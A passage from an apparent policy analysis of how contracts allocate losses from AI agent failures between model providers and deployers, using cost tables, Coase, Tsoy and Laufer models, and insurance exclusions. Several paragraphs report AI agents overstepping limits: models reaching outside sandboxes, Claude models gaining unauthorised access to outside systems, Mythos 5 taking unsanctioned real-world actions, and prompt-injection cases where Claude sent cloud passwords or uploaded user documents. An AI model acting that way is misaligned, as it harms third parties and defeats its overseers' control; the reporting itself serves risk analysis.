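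With all three measures in place, the models reached outside in at most 3.7% of scenarios. Misaligned use fell to zero in five of the six models and, according to Yang, to 0.1% in the sixth, Mythos 5. A deployer still using Mythos 5 could have cut misaligned use from 25.8% to 0.1% in these scenarios, below Mythos 5.2's rate without the measures.

That weakens the argument that only the provider could have prevented these failures. But Anthropic, which built auto mode, ran more than 1,700 scenarios to find out which instructions worked. A typical deployer could not afford to repeat that research, though it can copy six rules into a system prompt in an afternoon. The cheapest way to prevent this failure is probably for the provider to test once and publish the results, and for each deployer to apply them.

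Deployers can also make failures more likely by writing careless instructions. According to Faisal, removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, cut the rate of reaching outside by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. Removing deadlines and warnings about cost changed the rate by at most 6 points. The travel company can check its own system prompt for the first kind of text, and it knows better than Anthropic whether the agent needs broad authority.

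Human review is less reliable than contracts tend to assume. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of its permission requests and paid less attention as the requests multiplied. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but it does make an approval weak evidence that the user checked the request. A sandbox that let the agent work freely within fixed limits cut the number of requests by 84%, which leaves reviewers more time for each one. Claude Code's auto mode still misses about 17% of the actions in which an agent oversteps its task.

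Fixed limits on access can stop failures that training does not. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included a request to send cloud passwords to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Little marked the request as an attack, because it came from Claude's own user. Keeping the passwords out of the agent's reach, or blocking the outgoing message, would have prevented the loss whatever the model did. A deployer can usually do either more cheaply than a provider can train a model to distrust its own user.

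Both companies need to take precautions against hostile text from strangers. On one benchmark, attackers got past Claude Opus 4.7's defences about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, and 5% to 6% of the time with 100 adaptive attempts. The shop with an open complaints form should plan for the higher figure, because a fraudster can keep trying. Anthropic's training makes each attempt less likely to work, and the shop's $200 limit on automatic refunds caps the damage when one does.

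Limits on an agent can also be faulty. Anthropic's Cowork product let its agent contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service. An outside party showed that a malicious file could make Claude use that approved address to upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic concluded that the widely used isolation software had been dependable and that its own custom-built component had failed. Many deployers would have fewer security engineers than Anthropic to build such a component, so they have reason to use standard tools where they can.

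### Failures that needed two mistakes

In several recent incidents, either of two parties could probably have prevented the harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. An evaluation partner had built the tests and told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic had also switched off the cybersecurity safeguards, as is usual in such tests.

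The partner could have prevented the harm by checking the connection, a cheap and well-understood precaution. Anthropic could have trained the models to stop when they detected signs that a target was real. That would probably cost more, but it would also protect other customers who make a similar mistake. Under Shavell's formula, the training would be justified only if the remaining mistakes were frequent or harmful enough to make preventing them worth the cost.

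The UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access when it tested Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute no longer allows internet access as standard. That change would prevent many such actions whichever model is being tested. But a business whose agent has to book real hotels can't disconnect the agent from the internet, so the business depends more on the model's conduct.

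Providers are also better able than deployers to find rare failures. Anthropic found three of the four incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth later among records that the first search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A deployer has only its own agent's records, so it may not discover a failure that occurs once in a million tasks until it affects a customer.

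### What deployers learn from providers

A deployer can only guard against weaknesses it knows about. The most detailed source on these is usually the system card, the report a provider publishes on a model's test results. Providers are more candid in these cards than in their contracts, as the card for Mythos 5.1 shows. But the cards report averages from standard tests, and none of them gives an error rate for storm notices, so the travel company has to measure that on its own documents.

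Some results also depend on instructions that a deployer does not automatically receive. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, than through the programming interface without a system prompt, because the claude.ai system prompt includes safety instructions. According to the June 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic relied largely on the same method to address weaker results on self-harm and child safety. A deployer that evaluates a model on claude.ai may therefore overestimate the safety of its own product unless it writes similar instructions.

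Information can also arrive late. The system card for Mythos 5 is dated 9 June 2026, but Anthropic did not publish the Siren results until 24 November. A deployer that adopted the model in June had to write its system prompt without knowing which rules Siren would show to be effective. It would be hard to call that deployer the least-cost avoider between June and November, at least for failures that those rules would have prevented.

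Deployers may also have trouble seeing what an agent does. The isolation that contains Anthropic's Cowork also keeps out the customer's security software. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic accepts that this is not the same as live monitoring. A contract that requires the customer to oversee an agent is more reasonable if the product lets the customer see what the agent is doing.

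### Five hundred travel companies

The following example, with invented figures, shows what happens when the party that can prevent a failure most cheaply does not bear the loss. Suppose 500 travel companies run refund agents on the same model. Each pays the provider $240,000 a year and has a 2% chance a year of the $4.1 million failure described earlier. The provider could cut that chance to 1% for all of them by spending $2 million a year on better training and testing. Any one company could do the same for itself by spending $50,000 a year on extra checks.

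| | Provider improves the model | Every deployer adds its own checks |
|---|---|---|
| Total yearly cost | $2 million | $25 million |
| Expected loss prevented | $20.5 million | $20.5 million |
| Net result for everyone | Gain of $18.5 million | Loss of $4.5 million |
| Cost to each company that must decide | $2 million | $50,000 |
| Saving to that company | At most $1.2 million | At most $41,000 |

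The provider is the least-cost avoider, since its fix costs $4,000 per deployer and a deployer's own fix costs $50,000. But neither side has a financial reason to act. A deployer that bears the whole loss would spend $50,000 to avoid an expected loss of $41,000 (a 1% chance of losing $4.1 million). The provider's fix would cost $2 million in total and prevent an average of five failures a year. Because its liability is capped at $240,000 per failure, the provider would save at most $1.2 million.

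The provider would save $1.2 million only if it would otherwise have owed the full cap every time. If the disclaimer defeats most claims, the saving is close to zero. Lawsuits by outsiders could add to the provider's exposure, unless its customers have to indemnify it. Customers might also pay more for a safer model, but its liability to them does not justify the fix.

The fix is worth its cost to everyone combined once 49 companies use the model, because each gains $41,000. The provider saves at most $2,400 per deployer, so it would need at least 834 deployers for its savings on liability alone to cover the cost. With 49 to 833 deployers, the fix is worth making, but the contract gives the provider no reason to make it.

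The deployers could in theory pay $4,000 each to fund the fix, but 500 companies that may not know of one another would struggle to organise that. If it is unclear who can avoid an accident most cheaply, Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* favours placing the loss on the party that can most easily correct a mistake by paying someone else to act. Here that party is also the provider, which already has a contract with every deployer.

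The comparison would change if each deployer could spend $10,000 a year on software that stops the agent after an unusual number of cancellations. The software would reduce the loss from each failure by 80%, to $820,000, but wouldn't make failures rarer.

| Precautions taken | Yearly cost of precautions | Expected yearly loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $41 million | $41 million |
| Provider's fix only | $2 million | $20.5 million | $22.5 million |
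| Deployers' limits only | $5 million | $8.2 million | $13.2 million |
| Both | $7 million | $4.1 million | $11.1 million |

Each deployer would buy the limit, because it prevents $65,600 of expected loss for $10,000. The deployers would now be the single least-cost avoider, since their limits alone produce a lower total cost than the provider's fix alone. The total is lowest if both act, as in Shavell's analysis, but the contract still gives the provider no reason to act. Its failure to do so now costs $2.1 million a year, compared with $18.5 million when the deployers had no affordable precaution. The misallocation therefore costs the most when deployers have no cheap way to contain the loss.

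The company that can prevent a failure most cheaply may also be outside the contract. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, model an agent that works inside a user's account on someone else's platform. The user can invest in monitoring, the agent's provider in reliability and authorisation controls, and the platform in authentication and fraud detection. Zhang and Xu find that the provider invests too little in safety when the platform or outsiders bear some of the harm, because it captures only part of the value of reducing risk. Giving the platform complete control creates another problem, because the platform can then block agents after users and providers have paid to develop them.

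In the travel company's case, the platform is the hotel group's reservation system, which let the agent find and cancel rooms that other agencies had booked. The hotel group could have accepted cancellations only from the agency that made the booking. That would have protected the outsiders from every connected agent, whichever model it used, and would have prevented the $2.4 million in claims. It would not have protected the company's own customers, whose bookings the agent had permission to cancel.

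## Predicting how the allocation changes safety investment

Even when the contract leaves a loss with the deployer, the provider can still bear it through a lower price. Customers who know that a model makes expensive mistakes will pay less for it, so the provider can earn more by fixing the model even if it never owes damages. Moving the loss to the provider might then only raise the fee.

### Coase's argument that only the price changes

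The argument goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) imagined a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbouring farm, where a third steer would destroy another $3 of crops a year. If the cattle-raiser has to pay for the damage, the third steer costs an extra $3. If not, the farmer will offer up to $3 a year to keep the herd at two, and the cattle-raiser gives up that $3 by adding the steer. In both cases the steer is worth keeping only if the extra meat covers the $3 along with the other costs, so the herd is the same size whichever legal rule determines who pays whom.

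The same reasoning applies to a model. Suppose the travel company has a 2% chance each year of losing $4.1 million, and the provider could halve that chance for this one customer by spending $20,000 a year. That would prevent $41,000 of expected loss a year. The table assumes a basic fee of $240,000 and a provider that passes on exactly its costs.

| | Deployer bears the loss | Provider bears the loss |
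|---|---|---|
| Fee, including the fix | $260,000 | $301,000 |
| Deployer's expected loss | $41,000 | $0 |
| Deployer's total expected cost | $301,000 | $301,000 |

Without the fix, the deployer's total would be $322,000 under either arrangement. The fix therefore saves $21,000 whoever bears the loss, so the two companies would agree to make it if they bargained freely, knew the risk and could pay what they owed.

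Coase called the assumption of costless bargaining "very unrealistic". Medema (2020) writes in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* that Coase never meant to offer a theorem and used negotiated solutions as a "convenient fiction" to expose the errors of earlier economists. People have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. They will rearrange their rights only if the gain exceeds those costs. The travel company's gain is $21,000, and the lawyers' fees and technical checks for a special agreement with a large provider could easily use that up. The standard contract would then stay in force, and its allocation of the loss could determine whether anyone makes the fix.

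### A model of one provider and many deployers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives Coase's idea a more realistic setting, in which one provider serves several competing businesses. The paper's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The companies act in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much to invest in safety.
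2. It bargains with each deployer over the fee.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add.
4. The deployers compete by choosing how much to sell.

Each company anticipates the later steps. A deployer's cost per unit sold, before the fee, is

*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*.

Here *n* is the provider's safety investment and *k* is the deployer's, both measured in training examples. The parameter *a* is the cost that would remain with perfect training, and *b* sets the size of the accident costs that training can reduce. A larger *β* means those costs fall faster as training increases.

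The exponent *ρ* lies between 0 and 1 and discounts the provider's examples because they fit a deployer's task less well than the deployer's own data. If *ρ* is 0.5, 100 of the provider's examples are worth 10 of the deployer's. But the provider's examples make the model safer for every customer, while a deployer's examples help only that deployer.

In the basic version, only deployers pay for accidents. The provider still invests, because a safer model lets it charge more. However, it has already spent the money when it negotiates the fee, so each deployer can keep part of the gain. With a flat subscription, the provider's investment as a fraction of the amount that would be cheapest for the whole industry is

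*φ*^(1/(1 − *ρ*)),

where *φ* is the provider's bargaining power, between 0 and 1. This formula applies while deployers still add some training of their own.

Suppose there are ten deployers, *φ* and *ρ* are both 0.5, and a unit of training data costs either side $1,000. Each deployer wants the combined term *k* + *n*^*ρ* to reach 10. The first unit of *n* represents the model's existing safety and is free.

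| | What the provider chooses | What is cheapest for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's investment, *n* | 6.25 | 25 |
| Its value to each deployer, *n*^*ρ* | 2.5 | 5 |
| Training each deployer adds, *k* | 7.5 | 5 |
| Total cost of training | $80,250 | $74,000 |

The provider invests a quarter of the ideal amount, but the combined level is 10 in both columns because the deployers make up the difference. The provider's underinvestment wastes $6,250 but doesn't make the product less safe, as long as deployers can replace the provider's work with their own. A travel company can add examples of ambiguous notices if the provider lets it fine-tune the model, but many deployers can only write instructions and limit what the agent can access, which may be a poor substitute.

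How a provider charges also affects its investment in safety. A fee per token, the unit of text by which providers usually measure use, raises the deployer's cost per sale and so reduces its sales. The deployer loses more than a dollar of profit for every dollar the provider collects. If the ten deployers sold moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale of substitutability), a per-token fee would lower the provider's investment from 25% of the ideal amount to about 17%.

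Competition between deployers, by contrast, increases safety investment. A safer travel agency has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, so each agency invests more than would maximise the industry's combined profit. The extra spending may still benefit people whom accidents would have harmed.

### What happens when the provider shares the liability

In an appendix to Tsoy's paper, the provider pays part of the accident costs. If a regulator only divides the existing liability between provider and deployer, no company's investment or profit changes, because the provider passes its share on through a higher fee, as in Coase's argument. The provider still underinvests because it has to share the benefits of a safer model with its customers.

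A new liability for losses that neither company paid before can change investment. If training can prevent most of the accidents, the liability gives both companies more to gain from training. If most are unavoidable, it mainly makes the business less profitable, and investment may fall.

The model's result for divided liability assumes that the provider and the deployer bargain over the deployer's safety training as well as the fee. Ordinary contracts rarely meet this assumption. The provider needs to bargain over the training because it would otherwise pay for accidents that a careless deployer caused. Providers do ask for precautions in their usage policies, but they write those policies alone and can see few of the results.

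Suppose instead that the deployer chooses its training after the fee is settled and bears only half of the accident costs. With *β* equal to 1, Tsoy's formula for the deployer's choice then gives a combined level of about 7, down from 10. In that case, moving liability to the provider would make the product less safe unless the provider invested enough more to compensate.

Tsoy also restricts the model to fairly minor accidents whose frequency falls smoothly with more training data. Toxic replies and bad advice fit that description. A travel company's loss of $4.1 million in a single weekend fits less well, and an agent breaking into another company's servers doesn't fit at all.

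The companies in the model respond only to losses they bear themselves, such as fines and lost reputation, so harm they don't have to pay for doesn't affect their choices. In a separate extension, Tsoy counts uncompensated harm to consumers when judging the outcome. The ideal investment can then be higher or lower than before, because more investment prevents accidents but also makes the foundation model cheaper to use, and greater use produces more accidents.

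### How a duty on deployers can reduce safety

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) find that if a regulator sets a weak minimum level of safety for deployers alone, the final product can be less safe than it would be with no minimum.

In the simplest version of their game, the provider first brings the model to safety level *g*, and the deployer then raises it to a final level *s*. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two companies share. Suppose they split it equally, total revenue is 2*s*, and both cost constants are 1. Their payoffs are then

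provider: *s* − *g*²

deployer: *s* − (*s* − *g*)².

Without a floor, the deployer always adds 0.5, because any more safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The provider stops at 0.5 for the same reason. Final safety is 1.0, and each company earns 0.75.

Now suppose the deployer must bring safety to at least 0.9. The provider can invest nothing and leave the whole investment to the deployer. The deployer would prefer to stop at 0.5, but it has to continue to 0.9, which costs it 0.81. It earns only 0.09, which is still better than leaving the market. The provider's payoff rises from 0.75 to 0.9, and the product is less safe than it was without the rule.

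Laufer and colleagues' formulas give these results for other floors:

| Floor | Provider's level | Final safety | Provider's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Deployer 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Deployer 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Deployer 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Provider 0.6, deployer 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Only floors between 0.75 and 1.0 reduce safety in this example. With a floor below 0.75, the provider earns more by investing as before. A floor above 1.0 guarantees more safety than the companies would have chosen, although at 1.2 the deployer makes no profit.

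Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed split in which both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak floor backfires. A larger share for the provider widens the range of harmful floors. The effect also appears when the companies bargain over the split after learning about the floor, and in simulations where they invest in performance as well as safety.

The last row of the table shows a remedy, which is to set a minimum safety investment for both companies. Both would gain if each invested more, but neither can trust the other to do so. The deployer invests after the provider and would cut back once the provider had spent its money. The minimums make the promises to invest more credible, so the product is safer and both companies earn a higher profit.

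### Whether an oversight clause works like a floor

Like the floor, a contractual duty of oversight can reduce a provider's incentive to prevent mistakes, because the provider can rely on its customers to catch them. Under the terms for OpenAI's agentic features, for instance, the company knows in advance that customers must supervise their agents, and it has no matching duty to make the agents need less supervision.

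The resemblance is weaker in other respects. Laufer and colleagues' floor sets a minimum level of safety for the finished product, and the regulator imposes strict penalties on anyone who misses it. The duty of "oversight appropriate to the task" sets no level, and a provider usually learns whether a customer complied only after something has gone wrong. If customers ignore the duty, a provider that cut its own training would be selling a worse product, which would reduce its revenue too, so it can count on the duty only as far as it expects customers to comply.

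The provider also writes the clause. In the example above, a provider that could set and enforce a safety floor for the deployer would choose 2.25, more than twice the safety level without a rule, because it shares the revenue while the deployer does most of the work. A self-interested provider therefore has no particular reason to want a weak duty. The danger comes from duties it cannot fully enforce and from customers who have other suppliers and would reject a demanding duty.

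The comparison works best for a precise precaution, such as a separate speed limiter on a warehouse robot. With a limiter in place, the provider might spend less on teaching the model to drive slowly, which is sensible if the limiter is cheaper and more reliable. It would be a mistake for the provider to use a vague duty of human review to justify leaving a weakness that reviewers are likely to miss.

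In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level for deployers never reduces the provider's investment, but in Laufer and colleagues' game it can. Tsoy attributes the difference partly to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain probably matters most. In Tsoy's model, the companies settle the fee after the provider has invested, so a provider that invests more collects part of what each deployer saves on meeting the standard. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the companies agree how to share the revenue before the provider invests, so the provider can leave the work to the deployer without losing any of its share.

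Actual contracts have features of both. A three-year agreement at a fixed price is closer to Laufer and colleagues' game, because the provider can cut back without lowering its fee. A contract that charges by the token and lets the customer leave next month is closer to Tsoy's, provided the customer notices when the provider cuts back.

### Testing the no-effect result

Whether the allocation matters in practice depends on how far real contracts depart from Coase's assumptions. The table uses the earlier example of a $20,000 fix that prevents $41,000 of expected loss, $24,000 of which would fall on outsiders. Except where noted, outsiders recover their full losses and each company knows the risk.

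| Situation | If the deployer bears the loss | If the provider bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The companies can bargain cheaply | Fix made | Fix made |
| The deployer notices only a quarter of the improvement | Not made | Fix made |
| Outsiders recover nothing | Not made | Not made |
| The precaution is the deployer's own and the provider cannot see it | Fix made | Not made |

Standard take-it-or-leave-it contracts undermine Coase's result less than one might expect. A provider that knows a customer would pay up to $41,000 for a fix can add the fix and raise the price without negotiating. In Tsoy's model, a provider with more bargaining power invests more because it keeps more of the gain. In the earlier example, it would invest 81% of the ideal amount with *φ* at 0.9, compared with 25% at 0.5.

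One price and one set of terms cover customers with very different risks. A business that uses the model to write birthday messages gains nothing from better handling of hotel bookings and may leave if the fee goes up. The provider will therefore tend to neglect improvements that matter greatly to only a few customers, unless those customers are large enough to negotiate. Bargaining power also affects who receives compensation. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins and Klyman (2025) examine power differences along the AI supply chain as one influence on which remedies an injured party is likely to obtain.

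Safety that buyers cannot observe is a more serious problem. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that users may not know about failures that companies further up the chain have already identified. A deployer that notices only a quarter of the improvement would pay $10,250 for it, which doesn't cover the $20,000 cost. It would have to notice about half of the benefit for its payment to cover the fix. A provider that bears the loss doesn't need its customers to notice the improvement, because it saves the money itself.

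The travel company's effort can also be hidden from the provider. If the provider pays for every failure and can't tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything, the travel company has little reason to pay for the careful one. Making the provider bear the whole loss would therefore fix the provider's incentive to invest in safety but weaken the travel company's.

**Harm to outsiders.** Even perfect bargaining won't produce the fix if outsiders don't recover their losses. The fix would prevent $24,000 of expected harm to people who booked through other agencies. If those people never sue, or if courts refuse to compensate purely financial losses, the two companies gain only $17,000 from a fix that costs $20,000. They would both be better off without it, whichever of them the contract makes responsible.

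According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), any party that a rule shields from losses has an incentive to invest too little in safety. Changing the contract can correct this only for losses that the law already requires one of the two companies to pay.

The provider can finance fixes that benefit every deployer by raising its price, even though each customer would rather let the others pay. In the earlier example of 500 travel companies, it could fund the $2 million fix by charging each company another $4,000 a year, or 1.7% of the fee. The increase would be worth paying for any company that recognised even a tenth of its $41,000 benefit.

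As shown earlier, the provider's capped liability did not justify the fix, but even a little extra revenue from better-informed customers would. It then helps that the fix benefits many buyers, because the provider can spread the cost over them. This depends largely on whether business customers notice differences in safety and choose their models accordingly.

### Whether buyers pay for safer models

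The best market data show that customers pay a lot for something other than scores on intelligence benchmarks. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies business use of models through Microsoft Azure and OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same benchmark scores, yet consistently supplied less than 30% of the tokens used on OpenRouter.

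Safety, reliability, integration with other software, familiarity or better contract terms may each explain part of that premium, and the comparison cannot separate them. It does show that buyers do not choose on price and benchmark scores alone, so a provider may be able to earn money from safety.

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) used OpenRouter data covering just under 1% of the market. According to MIT Sloan, Nagle and Yue extrapolated from their results to estimate that switching to open models wherever it made sense could save about $25 billion a year. Nagle told the school that companies have some valid reasons not to switch, such as the expense of changing models, but that others rest on misconceptions. If buyers misjudge price and performance, which are fairly easy to compare, they probably misjudge rare failures more often.

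Switching costs also weaken customers' threat to leave. In any month, more than half of the firms that Demirer and colleagues observed relied on one model, and most of the others used a single model for over 90% of their usage. Across the market, though, the leading model typically kept first place for only a few months. A provider with a poor safety record might therefore lose new business before it lost established customers.

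Buyers can't use price as a reliable guide to safety either. Two studies from 2026 compared models in different price ranges and reached different conclusions. *Lumen-bench* (2026) tested models that operate software tools, in several languages, and found that the most expensive group had the lowest median rate of harmful actions. However, that group contained only six models, and the study presents its price comparisons as descriptive.

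*The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) tested whether six commercial models would endorse a user's premature decision. Endorsement was 12.9 points higher when users expressed emotion than in neutral conversations. The increase was significant in every model except Claude Opus and largest in Gemini Pro, one of the most expensive. A company that bought an expensive model to protect vulnerable customers could therefore have chosen one of the least suitable.

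These results suggest that a travel company has to test a model on its own task before paying more for safety. They concern only two kinds of failure, so they don't show that price and safety are unrelated in general.

In the survey of individual users reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the two most common frustrations with AI chat assistants were hallucination, at 22.4%, and content filtering, at 15.3%. Between 55% and 60% of paying users said they would change their behaviour if the price rose by 25%. Users of Grok, xAI's assistant, gave more weight to having fewer restrictions than users of any other product did.

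Hallucinations mainly hurt the user who relies on them, whereas many filters protect other people from what the user might do. A provider that responds only to what its users want therefore has good reason to reduce hallucinations but much less reason to maintain those filters. Business buyers may be more cautious, because outsiders can sue them. Still, the survey fits the theory's prediction that markets reward protecting customers more readily than protecting strangers.

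### Whether reputation disciplines providers

Damage to its reputation can cost a dangerous product most of its sales. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives examples from ordinary consumer markets. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Sales of Odwalla juice fell by 90% after an outbreak of food poisoning in 1996. Safety can also attract buyers, and Volvo has charged more for its cars partly because they perform well in crash tests.

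But buyers do not always punish the right company. Audi's American sales fell 69% after reports that its cars accelerated without warning, but a later government study attributed the problem to the drivers. The damage can also be temporary. Tylenol regained a 24% market share within months, with new tamper-resistant packaging and a large coupon campaign.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude from examples like these, and from studies of several widely sold products, that product liability often adds little to safety when market forces and regulation are already strong. It is also expensive, since victims and companies together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar that reaches a victim. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) defend product liability in a reply, *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, so the conclusion is far from settled.

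Providers could defend their disclaimers by arguing that they have commercial reasons to invest in safety even without a warranty. Foundation models are widely sold, journalists cover their failures, and a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI has a large business to protect. Anthropic made its newer models much less likely to reach outside a sandbox in tests, although its published terms contain no warranty about such behaviour. It may have done so partly to win customers, but fear of regulation or its own concern about safety may also have contributed.

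The argument from reputation is weaker for the failures that matter most to deployers. Polinsky and Shavell accept that reputation works poorly when harm is infrequent, hidden, delayed or hard to trace, and an agent's mistake often has several of these features. A traveller who loses a hotel room through such a mistake will blame the travel company and may never learn which model it used. Even the published decision on Air Canada's chatbot did not identify the supplier.

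The travel company knows which model it used, but it may be unable to tell whether the model, its own instructions or the reservation system caused the mistake. With a 2% yearly chance of a serious failure, a typical company would also go decades before its first one. The provider can more easily notice a pattern of failures across its customers, but it has a commercial reason not to publicise it.

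Reputation is least reliable as an incentive for safety when the harm falls on strangers. Polinsky and Shavell argue that the case for liability is stronger here than for harm to customers, because strangers cannot respond by buying less. Public attention can sometimes put similar pressure on a provider, as it seems to have done when Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but that dispute was national news for weeks. An outsider who loses a hotel room is unlikely to affect a provider's sales, and so depends much more on being able to sue.

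## Checking whether the party left with the loss can pay or insure

Winning a lawsuit doesn't guarantee payment. If a deployer owes $4 million and has only $500,000, most of the judgment stays unpaid. The deployer also had too little reason to prevent the accident. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, meaning it has too little money or insurance to pay the damages it could owe.

### Why a company with little to lose takes less care

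Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed that a company treats any liability above its assets as if it were equal to its assets. A deployer with $500,000 in assets loses everything whether the judgment is for $500,000 or $4 million, so only the first $500,000 of liability gives it a reason to take precautions.

Suppose a start-up with $500,000 in assets sells a booking agent built on a foundation model. Each year the agent has a 2% chance of costing outsiders $4 million, and a human approval step would cut that chance to 1%. The step prevents $40,000 of expected loss a year, but it saves the start-up only $5,000 (1% of $500,000). If the step costs $20,000 a year, the start-up won't pay for it, even though it prevents twice that much expected loss.

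The table gives the most a company would pay for the step, depending on its assets and the legal rule.

| Company's assets | Liable for every accident | Liable only if it skipped the step |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| $1 million | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| $2 million | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| $4 million or more | $40,000 | $40,000 |

The negligence rule in the last column works better for poorer companies because a company that can prove it took the step escapes liability completely. (The column stops at $40,000 because a court weighing costs against benefits would not require a more expensive step.)

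Shavell also found that judgment-proof companies take on too many risky activities. Without the step, the start-up's agent causes $80,000 of expected harm a year, but the start-up expects to pay only $10,000 of it. It would therefore keep selling an agent that earned it $30,000 a year.

A start-up can have more to lose than its cash in the bank. If investors value the business at $20 million and a judgment would destroy it, the owners have a much stronger reason to be careful than if they stood to lose only the cash. The incentive to be careful is weakest at a company with few assets and poor prospects.

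### Where the unpaid loss goes

If the outsiders can sue only the start-up, they bear $3.5 million. If they can also recover from the provider, the provider bears that $3.5 million, because even an uncapped indemnity from the start-up is worth at most $500,000. A provider with many small customers therefore still has some financial reason to improve its model, even though the contract appears to remove that reason. However, courts may not let outsiders recover purely financial losses.

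A vendor's promise to cover losses is also limited by what the vendor can pay. If a vendor with $500,000 agrees to a $1 million liability cap, the deployer can collect at most $500,000 unless the vendor is insured. A deployer negotiating a higher cap should also ask to see the vendor's accounts and insurance policy.

The large providers can pay for ordinary failures. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares in October. If each of the 500 travel companies in the earlier example suffered a $4.1 million failure in the same week, the total of $2.05 billion would be under 2% of the money on hand. The standard contract can therefore move a loss from a company that could easily pay it to one that can't.

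Much larger losses could exceed what even a provider can pay. Anthropic has about $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power, so not all of its cash would be available to victims. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Like the start-up, a provider could not pay in full for a disaster that cost more than everything it owns, so liability alone gives it too little reason to prevent one.

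### How providers insure themselves

Insurance covers only a small part of the largest providers' exposure. In October 2025, Semafor relayed a report that OpenAI had up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, though sources disputed the figure.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the money as coming from Anthropic's own balance sheet. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports only that insurance did not cover the full amount. Either way, Anthropic paid at least part of the settlement itself, which gives it a stronger reason to avoid another such claim than if insurers had paid it all.

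Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It adds that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe one (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

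Insurers are also worried about claims against executives. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that insurers were preparing for multimillion-dollar claims over agents that had escaped their makers' control, according to a Chinese summary, 金融界's *英媒称保险公司正准备应对因AI代理“失控”而引发的数百万美元索赔* (2026). After incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, insurers and their lawyers were studying whether they would have to pay, including under directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, which covers executives who are sued over how they ran a company. Florida is already trying to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Such suits would influence an executive's decisions less if the executive had a D&O policy, unless the insurer demanded better safety practices in return.

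### What ordinary policies now exclude

Many business insurance policies do not mention AI, so they may cover AI losses by default. The law firm Fenwick says that a cyber policy could cover a data breach involving an AI system, and that a technology errors and omissions (E&O) policy could cover liability for software failures. Insurers are now adding explicit terms about AI, most often exclusions.

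The best-known exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy wording. It introduced three optional forms in January 2026. One, ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, when the injury arises out of generative AI. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the forms define generative AI as a trained system with "the ability to create content or responses".

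That definition depends on the model's capabilities, regardless of what it was doing when the harm occurred. The furniture shop's warehouse robot runs on Claude, which can write text, so the exclusion could apply to a delivery driver's injury even though the robot wrote nothing. The shop might learn only after the accident that its general liability policy no longer covers one of the most common claims a warehouse faces.

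The table shows which exclusion matters for which failure.

| Policy | What it typically covers | AI exclusion or dispute | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury, property damage, defamation | ISO form CG 40 47 excludes all three; CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury | The robot hits the driver |
| Products liability | Injury and damage from products sold | ISO form CG 35 08 | A robot maker's navigation software causes the same accident at a customer's site |
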